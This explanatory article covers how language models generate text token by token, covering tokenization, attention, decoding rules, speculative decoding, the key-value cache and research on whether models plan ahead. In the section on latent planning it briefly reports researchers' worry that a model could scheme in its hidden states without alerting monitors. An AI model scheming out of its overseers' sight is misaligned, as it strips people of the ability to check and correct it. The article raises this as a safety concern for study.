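# How language models generate text one token at a time, and whether they plan ahead

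## Tokens, predictions and what it would mean to plan

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In an illustration from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Systems such as GPT, Claude and Llama use this procedure, called autoregressive generation.

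People writing a rhyming poem often have the end of a line in mind before they start it. Researchers disagree about whether a system that commits to one word at a time can do something similar.

### Tokens

The units are not quite words. Before a text reaches the model, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. By the rules that Jurafsky and Martin describe for OpenAI's GPT-4o in the textbook's 2025 draft, a short sentence comes out like this:

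Any | how | , | she's | seen | Jane | 's | flowers

That makes eight tokens for five words. "Anyhow" splits because it is capitalized and opens the sentence; in lower case, in the middle of a sentence, it would be one token. A common algorithm for building the list of tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The finished vocabulary holds roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them suited to English. For example, one Spanish recipe sentence of 16 words takes 33 tokens, while its English translation takes 18. So "three tokens ahead" can mean three words ahead, or the rest of a single long word.

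### The chain rule

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens of a text. At step t the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability given the tokens already there, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). These numbers add up to one, and together they form the next-token distribution. Multiplying them along the text gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to n

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

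This chain rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, including texts by people who planned every line, so it doesn't limit how much forethought a text can contain. If poets often end a certain kind of line with "night", the exact probabilities for the opening words of that line already reflect this. Any limit has to come from what a particular network can compute, what it learned, or how a program picks tokens.

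Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked with such probabilities by hand. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he described a message source that emits one symbol after another, each with a probability that depends on earlier symbols, and then built samples of imitation English. To make each letter depend on the one before, he opened a book at random, noted a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. Doing the same with words produced a passage containing "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Each sample was coherent over about twice the span covered by its probabilities. A machine's text can therefore seem to be heading somewhere without any foresight, since Shannon picked each of those ten words using only the one before it.

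Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* tested how well a person could predict text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after every miss, and got 89 of 129 letters (69%) right. Misses were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. Accuracy improved with context, from 58 correct first guesses in 100 when the five preceding letters were known to 80 in 100 when a hundred were known. From such scores, Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, the uncertainty of a coin toss, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

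Shannon also had a subject guess backwards, from the end of a passage to its start. The subject found this much harder, but correct first guesses fell only from 70 to 66 on samples of 101 letters. The chain rule also works in that direction and gives the same total. Calculating from left to right is convenient, but it doesn't show the order in which a writer had the ideas.

Early language models got their probabilities from counts of short word sequences, so they could use only the last few words. Neural networks began to replace the counts in 2003. *Introduction to Transformers* (Jurafsky, Martin and Inkpen, 2025) gives rough dates of 2015 for attention, 2017 for the transformer, and 2018 for pretraining, in which a model is first trained on large amounts of text. Current models still estimate a next-token distribution, but they condition on far more text than Shannon could and do a great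 deal of computing between reading it and producing the probabilities.

### Inside a transformer

Any plan would have to be in that computation. The transformer is the standard network design for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin picture it as a row of columns, one for each token, and a column's place in the row is its position. At the bottom of each column, the network turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) write it as h with two indices, one for the layer and one for the position. At the top of the last column, the network converts the final hidden state into the next-token distribution. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens to that distribution.

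Within a layer, one component (the feedforward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions. For each position i it computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and then proceeds as follows:

- It scores the current position against each position j up to and including i, by multiplying query and key: qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of these vectors.
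- It turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one.
- It sums the value vectors with those weights, Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and a further matrix fits the sum to the size of the hidden state.

A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values; they are its attention heads.

The sum stops at j = i, so no position receives information from a later one. For example, the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" could continue with "was too tired", where "it" is the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" is the road. At "it", the network can give high weight to both nouns, and the hidden state there may carry some information about each until a later word shows which one is meant.

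The backward-only rule makes planning easier to study. The hidden state at the end of a poem's first line cannot contain anything copied from the second line, even if an experimenter feeds in the finished poem, so any information it holds about the second line is a forecast or something that could be used to make one. The model also has plenty of room for forecasts. Only the top hidden state of the last column turns directly into a prediction. The others, at every layer and every earlier position, can hold information that is of no use for predicting the next token, and later positions can pick it up through attention.

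### Does one token at a time exclude planning?

Arguments that language models do not plan start from their output. In their survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) write that generation proceeds locally, "without a representation of, or commitment to, a global plan". A model cannot revise an early word once a later one turns out badly. They add that a model asked how many words its own answer contains will almost always miscount. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that models that predict tokens rather than states of the world cannot plan.

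*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that this confuses a model's interface with its internal representation, because the output is a token but the hidden states behind it can encode much more. Oddly, Wyatt and colleagues later make a similar point. They cite work in which a single hidden state encodes information about several future tokens, and describe the model as actively planning ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on rhyme in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead.

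The reply is right that a system can emit one token at a time and still look further ahead. But this doesn't show whether any given model does. The answer depends heavily on what counts as planning, and researchers have used that word for quite different findings.

### Three things called planning

Ma and Rui use a rhyming couplet to study the question. The first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Stop the model at the line break, before it has written any of the second line. There are at least three claims someone might make about its hidden states:

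1. An observer can predict from them that the line will end in "night".
2. Something in them causes the model to write "night" eight words later.
3. That same something also influences "and hoped that dawn would end the", so that "night" fits when it comes.

To support a claim of prediction, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that guesses the later text from a hidden state. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could do well on a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan. In the couplet, the rhyme sound is already present in "fright", and attention may carry it to the line break without any later step using it there, as Ma and Rui caution. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer from information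 that the model itself never combined.

Even a very good score leaves these explanations open. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe to predict the word after "a" or "an" from a model's hidden state just before the model wrote the article. In late layers, that word was among the probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time at best, far more often than in comparison text. The hidden state therefore contains information about the word, but a probe alone cannot show whether that information determines the choice of article.

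To show causation, researchers have to change the hidden state, let the model continue, and see whether the later word changes. Hanna and Ameisen use the term **forward planning** when an internal representation causes the model to produce a specific token or concept beyond the very next token. They show how little this can involve with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop "Austin" from appearing, though the word "is" would presumably have come anyway.

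That example lacks **backward planning**, in which the representation of the goal also leads the model to write a context that accommodates it. The smallest case is a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". If the model writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant", a later word has determined an earlier one. In the couplet, a line meant to end in "night" can have dawn bring something to an end, while a line meant to end in "light" would probably need a different verb. The name is slightly unfortunate because only the reasoning runs backwards, from the goal to the steps that lead there. The representation forms first, at the line break or before, and the model draws on it through attention when writing the words in between, as it would on any earlier information.

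Hanna and Ameisen require both conditions to call something planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if some internal feature encodes a future token and subtracting that feature changes the token. An effect on the words in between is expected but is not part of the definition. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use "forward planning" to mean forming a representation that encodes properties of the later word, and require causation only for *successful* planning. An advantage of Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition is that a probe result alone can never count as planning.

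Even the strict version requires less than many people mean by "planning". A model could meet both conditions without comparing "night" with "sight" or "light". Maar and colleagues accept this. They expect simple, heuristic planning, comparable to the way people prepare their next words while speaking, and they think rhyme needs no more. A skeptic who defines planning as searching through alternatives, as a chess program does, could accept every such result and still doubt that models plan.

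### Latent and written plans

A model can also write out its plan. Before composing the second line, it might write "words that rhyme with fright: night, light, sight" and then choose among them. Maar and colleagues call this kind of plan explicit because it is part of the output. The usual form is chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the input for everything after it. Some experimental designs are harder to classify. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes one called Coconut, which feeds a hidden state back into the network in place of a token, so the intermediate steps never become words.

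**Latent planning** takes place in hidden states and leaves no written record. The argument about single tokens mainly concerns this kind of planning, since a model can plainly write out a plan, good or bad, one token at a time. Latent planning also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model could scheme in its hidden states without alerting monitors, and Ma and Rui note that tests of behavior alone may underestimate how much latent planning a model does.

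## How each token is chosen and fed back

The network only produces a probability distribution over the next token. An ordinary program outside the network then picks a token, and its selection rule can make the output look more or less farsighted than the model's probabilities are.

Take the unfinished sentence "The weather today is", an example from the blog of vLLM (2026), a widely used program for running language models. One turn of the loop goes like this:

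1. The tokenizer turns the text into a row of token numbers.
2. The network runs one forward pass over the row.
3. At the top of the last column, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. A function called the softmax converts the scores into the next-token distribution.
5. A decoding rule picks one token from the distribution, say "sunny".
6. The program adds "sunny" to the input, and the next pass runs on "The weather today is sunny".

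In practice, the program stores internal vectors for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

The loop ends when the decoding rule picks the stop token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a text, or when the text reaches a length limit. The network gives the stop token a probability at every step, as it does every other token, so the loop itself doesn't set the length of an answer in advance.

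### Scores, softmax and temperature

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. Write zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the distribution favors high scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only three candidates after "The weather today is", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, for a total of 62.99. Dividing each exponential by its total gives the probabilities:

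| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| cold | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more probable relative to unlikely ones, but keeps their order the same. Going from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

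### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "sunny". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would pick "sunny" in about two runs out of three and "Tuesday" in about one out of eleven.

Plain sampling can pick a token that makes no sense in context, such as "Tuesday", because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Each of these tokens is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and their probabilities can add up. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes this "unreliable tail" as a possible reason why plain sampling can produce incoherent text, and defines two common remedies. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, "Tuesday" is removed, and "sunny"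 and "cold" get 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p = 0.9, it also keeps "sunny" and "cold", since 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910, but the size of this set changes from step to step. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, the set tends to range from one token to a thousand.

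That paper also compared generated text with human text. Methods that maximize probability produced text that was too probable and lacked variety, while plain sampling produced text that was less probable than what people write. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for cutting off the tail. It proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in the true distribution, even though the model's probabilities contain errors.

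*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) points out that all these rules amount to plain sampling from an adjusted distribution. Greedy decoding, for instance, sets every probability except the largest to zero.

Some developers no longer let customers choose the settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value a user sends. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the error message returned for any temperature other than 1. The documentation for Kimi, a Chinese family of models, lists one model with top-p fixed at 0.95.

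### The best next token and the best text

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.4, and the best one after B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A, the more probable first token, and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The best text starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

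Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several unfinished texts at once. At each step it extends each text with every possible token, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the n most probable results, where n is the beam size. With a beam size of 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step, compares 0.24 with 0.36 after the second, and returns the text that starts with B. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam size of 1. A larger beam can still drop the most probable text if that text begins with enough improbable tokens.

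Plain sampling has no such bias. It picks B in 40% of runs and then the best continuation in 90% of those, so it produces that text in 36% of all runs, which is the probability the model gives it. The same holds for a text of any length, because the chance of drawing all its tokens in order is the product of their probabilities, which by the chain rule is the model's probability for the whole text.

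Choosing one token at a time is therefore not shortsighted in itself, since the 0.6 for A is the total probability of all texts that start with A. If a model's distribution over couplets favored lines that rhyme and make sense, sampling word by word would produce such lines just as often as sampling whole couplets. The hard part is getting the first word's probability right, because the network has to do so without listing all the possible endings.

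Sampling at a low temperature no longer matches the model's distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) corrects a common belief that lowering the temperature at each token favors the most probable whole texts. The example above shows the difference if A has two more continuations with probability 0.3 each, and B has one more with probability 0.1. The second column of numbers below shows the probabilities with a temperature of 0.5 at each token. The third shows the result of squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them.

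| Text | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best continuation | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| A, second continuation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| A, third continuation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| B, best continuation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| B, other continuation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

At a low temperature, the best text becomes less likely, and a text starting with A overtakes it. This happens because temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the texts that start with each token and then squares the sum, which gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. Squaring each text's probability before adding would give A a weight of 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.122 and B a weight of 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131. Squaring before adding therefore favors a first token that leads to one very good ending, while temperature sampling favors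 one that leads to many mediocre endings.

Karan and Du built a procedure that approximates the second method. It picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable the two versions are. Without further training, models using this procedure came close to the results of reinforcement learning on a set of math problems and exceeded them on a set of programming problems. Karan and Du say the approach has an implicit bias toward planning, but the looking ahead happens in a program that rewrites and compares texts, so it isn't evidence that a single forward pass looks ahead.

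### When the most probable text is empty

If finding the most probable text were a good substitute for planning, a search guaranteed to find it should produce excellent writing. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran such a search on a machine translation system of the time. Their program could not try every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. But adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the program could abandon any unfinished translation as soon as it became less probable than the best finished one found so far.

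They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation:

| Method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For over half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the stop token. Ordinary decoding worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable output. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same pattern. Quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as larger beams produced translations that were too short.

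Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for failing to account for whether a translation covers its source. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argue in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) that even a perfect model could have this problem. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, while each bad text has a probability of 10⁻¹³. Any one of the bad texts is far more probable than any good abstract, yet sampling would produce a bad text only once in a trillion tries. An empty answer can be the most probable output for the same reason, since it has only one wording while the good answers split their probability among a huge number.

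Their measurements fit this explanation. In the translation model they tested, an empty translation became less probable as source sentences got longer, but it was more often the single most probable output, because the number of good translations grew faster than the probability of an empty one fell. When LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, was given 1,000 prompts, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. The share fell to 16% and 7.7% in two versions that other developers had trained further to follow instructions. The problem is therefore not limited to translation, though these models are now old and small.

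Sampling has the opposite weakness, because small chances of error add up over a long text. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. The most probable story would have no errors, but a sampled story would contain ten on average, and fewer than one in 30,000 sampled stories would have none.

Searching over texts is therefore different from planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Beam search compares possible continuations without requiring the network to represent any later word, and a network could represent a later word even under greedy decoding.

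### No delete key

The ordinary loop never removes a token, but a model can still correct itself by writing more. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it can continue with "or rather, Canberra". The mistake stays in the input, however, and the model predicts every later token from text that includes it.

Sampling complicates any plan. The forward pass that gives "sunny" a probability of 0.665 and "cold" 0.245 is over before the program makes its random draw, and the network receives the result only as input to the next pass. Suppose a model is heading for "and hoped that dawn would end the night", but the draw after "would" is "bring" instead of "end". The word "night" no longer fits well, but "light" does, and it still rhymes with "fright". So a useful plan has to work with different possible draws, or the model has to be able to replace it partway through the line.

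### Drafting several tokens at once

Many systems now deliver tokens in bursts, usually because they use **speculative decoding**, a way to speed up the loop. The bursts don't necessarily mean that the model has composed a whole phrase in advance.

Ordinary generation is slow mainly because the hardware has to load the network's weights from memory for each pass, and this can take much longer than the arithmetic. But a network can check a given text much faster than it can write one. No position receives information from a later one, so a single pass over a text produces the next-token distribution at every position in it. Leviathan and colleagues used this to let a small, fast model guess ahead for a large one. Write q(x) for the probability that the small model gives token x at some position and p(x) for the probability from the large model. Each round has these steps:

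1. The small model writes a draft of several tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model runs once over the text and the draft, which yields p at every drafted position and at the position after the draft.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts token x if p(x) is at least q(x), and otherwise accepts it with probability p(x) / q(x).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution: p(x) − q(x) wherever that is positive, rescaled to add up to one.
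5. If it has accepted the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's distribution at the end.

In vLLM's example, the small model continues "The weather today is" with "sunny and warm outside". The program accepts the first two words, replaces "warm" with "clear" and discards "outside". One pass of the large model has added three tokens, and the text now reads "The weather today is sunny and clear".

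With the accept-reject rule, tokens come out with exactly the large model's probabilities. Take A and B again, where the large model's probabilities p are 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the small model's probabilities q are 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts A in 80% of rounds, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so A comes out 60% of the time. The small model drafts B in the other 20% of rounds, and the program always accepts it. The program rejects A in 20% of all rounds and draws a replacement. The replacement is always B, because p is greater than q only for B, so B comes out 40% of the time in total.

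In general, a token x is drafted and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and it replaces a rejected token with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x) however bad the small model is, so a bad draft slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of the output.

The time saved depends on the acceptance rate α, the average chance that the program accepts a drafted token. If that chance is the same at every position, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens per round. With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the average is 3.69 tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took only 9 passes of the large model. When their best small model did the drafting, an 11-billion-parameter system for translation and summarization ran 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast.

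Those tests served one request at a time. Commercial systems usually process many requests together in a batch, which leaves less idle hardware for checking drafts that may prove useless. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) and *AgentSpec* (2026) measured how the gain shrinks with batching. All three tested versions of EAGLE, a small add-on network that drafts text from the large model's hidden states.

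| Source | Model and task | Speed-up, one request | Speed-up, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, school math | 1.73× | 1.21× (128 requests) |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | Llama 3.1 8B, school math | 1.93× | 1.14× (16 requests) |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, coding agent | over 2.5× | slower than ordinary decoding (above 32 requests) |

Larger models show a similar range. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) tested several at a batch size of 32 with drafts of three tokens. The latest version, EAGLE-3, made them between 1.06 and 1.90 times as fast. Some newer models write drafts with extra output layers trained to predict tokens beyond the next one, which gave speedups of 1.20 and 1.45 times. A cruder method that copies repeated phrases from earlier text slowed generation down. With EAGLE-3, Llama 3.3 70B produced 3.00 tokens per round on coding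 tasks but only 2.04 on roleplay, where the next words are harder to guess.

Vendors advertise larger speedups. NVIDIA reports a more than 15-fold gain for DFlash, which drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass. That figure measures the total output of a group of chips when every user must receive 500 to 600 tokens per second, a speed that ordinary decoding can barely deliver to more than a few users. For a single request, NVIDIA reports that DFlash more than doubles the speed.

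The guarantee about unchanged output holds in practice, apart from rounding. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) confirmed it with statistical tests on a consumer machine, and found token-for-token identical text under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues saw some differences, even with greedy decoding. *DominoTree* (2026) explains that checking several positions at once adds up the same numbers in a different order, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Ordinary decoding has the same instability. When Liu and colleagues changed only the batch size, without drafting, the average answer length varied between 674 and 737 tokens.

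Tokens that arrive in bursts are therefore not evidence that the large model plans, because they follow the same distribution as tokens produced one by one. A draft can succeed without much foresight. Leviathan and colleagues also tried drafting translations with a simple table of which token tends to follow which, much like Shannon's word-pair experiment. The program accepted about a fifth of the table's guesses, enough to make the large model 1.25 times as fast.

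## The context window and what carries over between steps

In every pass, the network works only with the tokens the program gives it. The largest number it can take in at once is its **context window**. The user's words usually fill very little of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, a programming assistant, in which 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. Of these, 4,200 are core instructions for the model and 2,120 are standing instructions from the user and the project. The rest covers notes from earlier sessions, the working environment and lists of available tools. The user's request to fix a login bug then adds 45 tokens. Claude reads four files to find the bug, which adds 6,900 more. Its explanations, edits and test results also become part of the input.

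The imbalance grows with longer documents. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had a Claude agent (a model that works in a loop and calls other programs) compare eight reviews of organisms used in research on aging. By the end, its input held 335,279 tokens, of which the reviews made up 96.3%, the agent's own text 1.7% and the task description 0.1%.

The largest context windows of the leading commercial models hold about a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million tokens for that model, released in September 2026, and The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* gives the same figure for its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, shared between input and output. The input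 can take up at most 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the longest output the model can write. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a window of up to 256,000 tokens for that open model. A product can set a lower limit than the model allows. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a window of 500,000 tokens in Anthropic's chat app and a million in Claude Code.

### Why the window has a limit

Product Talk's *Context Rot* lists three constraints on the size of the context window: the computation a long input requires, the memory it uses, and the length of the texts used to train the model.

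Attention makes the amount of computation grow quickly with the length of the text. In every attention head of every layer, the model computes a score between each position and itself, and between each position and every earlier one. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 scores per head, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to length.

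For short texts, attention accounts for little of the arithmetic needed to generate a token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts about two arithmetic operations per weight for each new token, or 140 billion for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Attention adds 4 × head size × heads × layers operations for every token already in the context. For this model, that is 4 × 128 × 64 × 80, or about 2.6 million. By these formulas, attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the network once the context exceeds about 53,000 tokens.

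Training length matters partly because of how a network tracks order. The attention computation described so far scores earlier positions by their content and adds up their value vectors, and a sum is the same in any order. The first layer would compute the same result at a period following "dog bites man" as at one following "man bites dog". Models therefore use some form of **position encoding**. Many current ones apply it to the queries and keys just before comparing them, as the equations in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) show.

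The most common method, rotary encoding, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair, like an arrow, by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose one pair turns by 10 degrees per position. A query at position 7 then turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40 degrees. Their score depends on the 30-degree difference, which would be the same at positions 107 and 104. The score therefore reflects the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Other pairs turn faster or slower, so that scores can reflect both small and large distances.

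A text much longer than any in training contains distances between tokens that the network has never had to handle. The network can still run on such a text, but training has not prepared it to compute sensible attention weights at those distances.

### The key-value cache

The memory mostly holds keys and values already computed for the text. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token to the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values, and the program can keep them in the key-value cache. It doesn't keep the queries, because each query is used only at its own position.

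Take "The weather today is" again, and treat each word as one token:

1. The network processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. At every layer it computes a key and a value for each of the four positions, and the program stores them.
2. The program picks "sunny" as before.
3. The next pass takes in only the token "sunny". At every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for this one position. The program appends the key and the value to the cache, and the query scores all five stored keys.
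4. The program picks the word after "sunny" and repeats step 3 with it. This phase is called decoding as well, though here the word covers the whole pass, including the choice of a token.

Without a cache, the network would have to process the entire text again for each new token. To write 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 10,000, it would process about 10.5 million token positions, compared with about 11,000 with a cache.

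But the network still has to read the stored entries. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) explains that the attention computation in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the computation at each later step grows in proportion to the number of entries in the cache. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". *Moment-KV* (2026) points out that a long answer can also fill the memory after a short prompt, because each generated token adds an entry, as each prompt token does.

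The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128, and it usually stores each number in 2 bytes. The cache holds both keys and values, so one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 43 GB. At a million tokens, it would need 328 GB, more than four of NVIDIA's H100 chips can hold, and the model's weights need another 140 GB.

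Serving many users at once makes this worse. They can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

Designers have mainly shrunk the cache by reducing the number of key-value heads. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in each layer, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Most open-weight models now do something similar, according to *PeekKV* (2026). The table shows how the cache size would change if more or fewer query heads shared each set and the model were otherwise the same.

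| Key-value heads per layer | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (no sharing) | 2.62 MB | 344 GB |
| 8 (groups of eight) | 0.33 MB | 43 GB |
| 1 (all heads share) | 0.04 MB | 5.4 GB |

According to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026), sharing a single set of keys and values among all heads lowers quality somewhat and can make training unstable, while a moderate number of groups keeps quality close to that of the full design. DeepSeek's V2 model instead stores one compressed vector per layer, from which it can reconstruct keys and values. This takes 69,120 bytes per token.

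### Does a model start afresh at each token?

Language models reuse some of their earlier computation when generating each new token, although they are often described as rereading the whole text before every token and forgetting everything in between. If nothing carried over, a model could hardly carry out a plan, because it would have to work out the plan again for every token.

The cache only saves repeated computation, as *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) explains. A program could delete it after every token, run the network over the full text again, and get the same next-token distribution, apart from rounding. The cache therefore contains no information about the past that the program couldn't recompute from the tokens.

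Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and keep it secret. Sampling each token is the only random step in generation, so two conversations with identical text also have identical caches. If the cache encodes a secret number at all, it is the same number in both conversations.

Besides the text, the model carries over a cache of results the network has already computed at every position and layer. For a text of 131,072 tokens, this cache is about 80,000 times as large as the token numbers themselves, which fit into half a megabyte at 4 bytes each. If the network has figured out that "it" in an earlier sentence refers to the chicken, later positions can use that result through attention instead of deriving it again.

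A plan can also persist from step to step without appearing in the output. Suppose that at the end of the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the network has selected "night" as the next rhyme by layer 40 of 80. The keys and values at the line break in layers 41 and above can then carry "night". When the model generates "hoped" or "end", attention in those layers can read it, although the word appears nowhere in the text. (Researchers found planned rhymes at this kind of newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku.) Deleting the cache wouldn't destroy the plan, because the hidden states at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so a new pass would rebuild the same plan in the same place.

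Later positions might not use the "night" stored in the hidden state at the line break. The model might instead work out a rhyme for "fright" from scratch when the line is nearly over. The couplet would look the same either way, so the only way to find out is to change that hidden state and see whether the rhyme changes.

A stored plan also can't change, because the program writes each entry only once. If an unlucky draw puts "bring" where the plan called for "end", as in the earlier example, the entry at the line break still encodes "night". A revised plan has to form at a later position, and the positions after that have to give it more weight than the old one.

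### What cannot carry over

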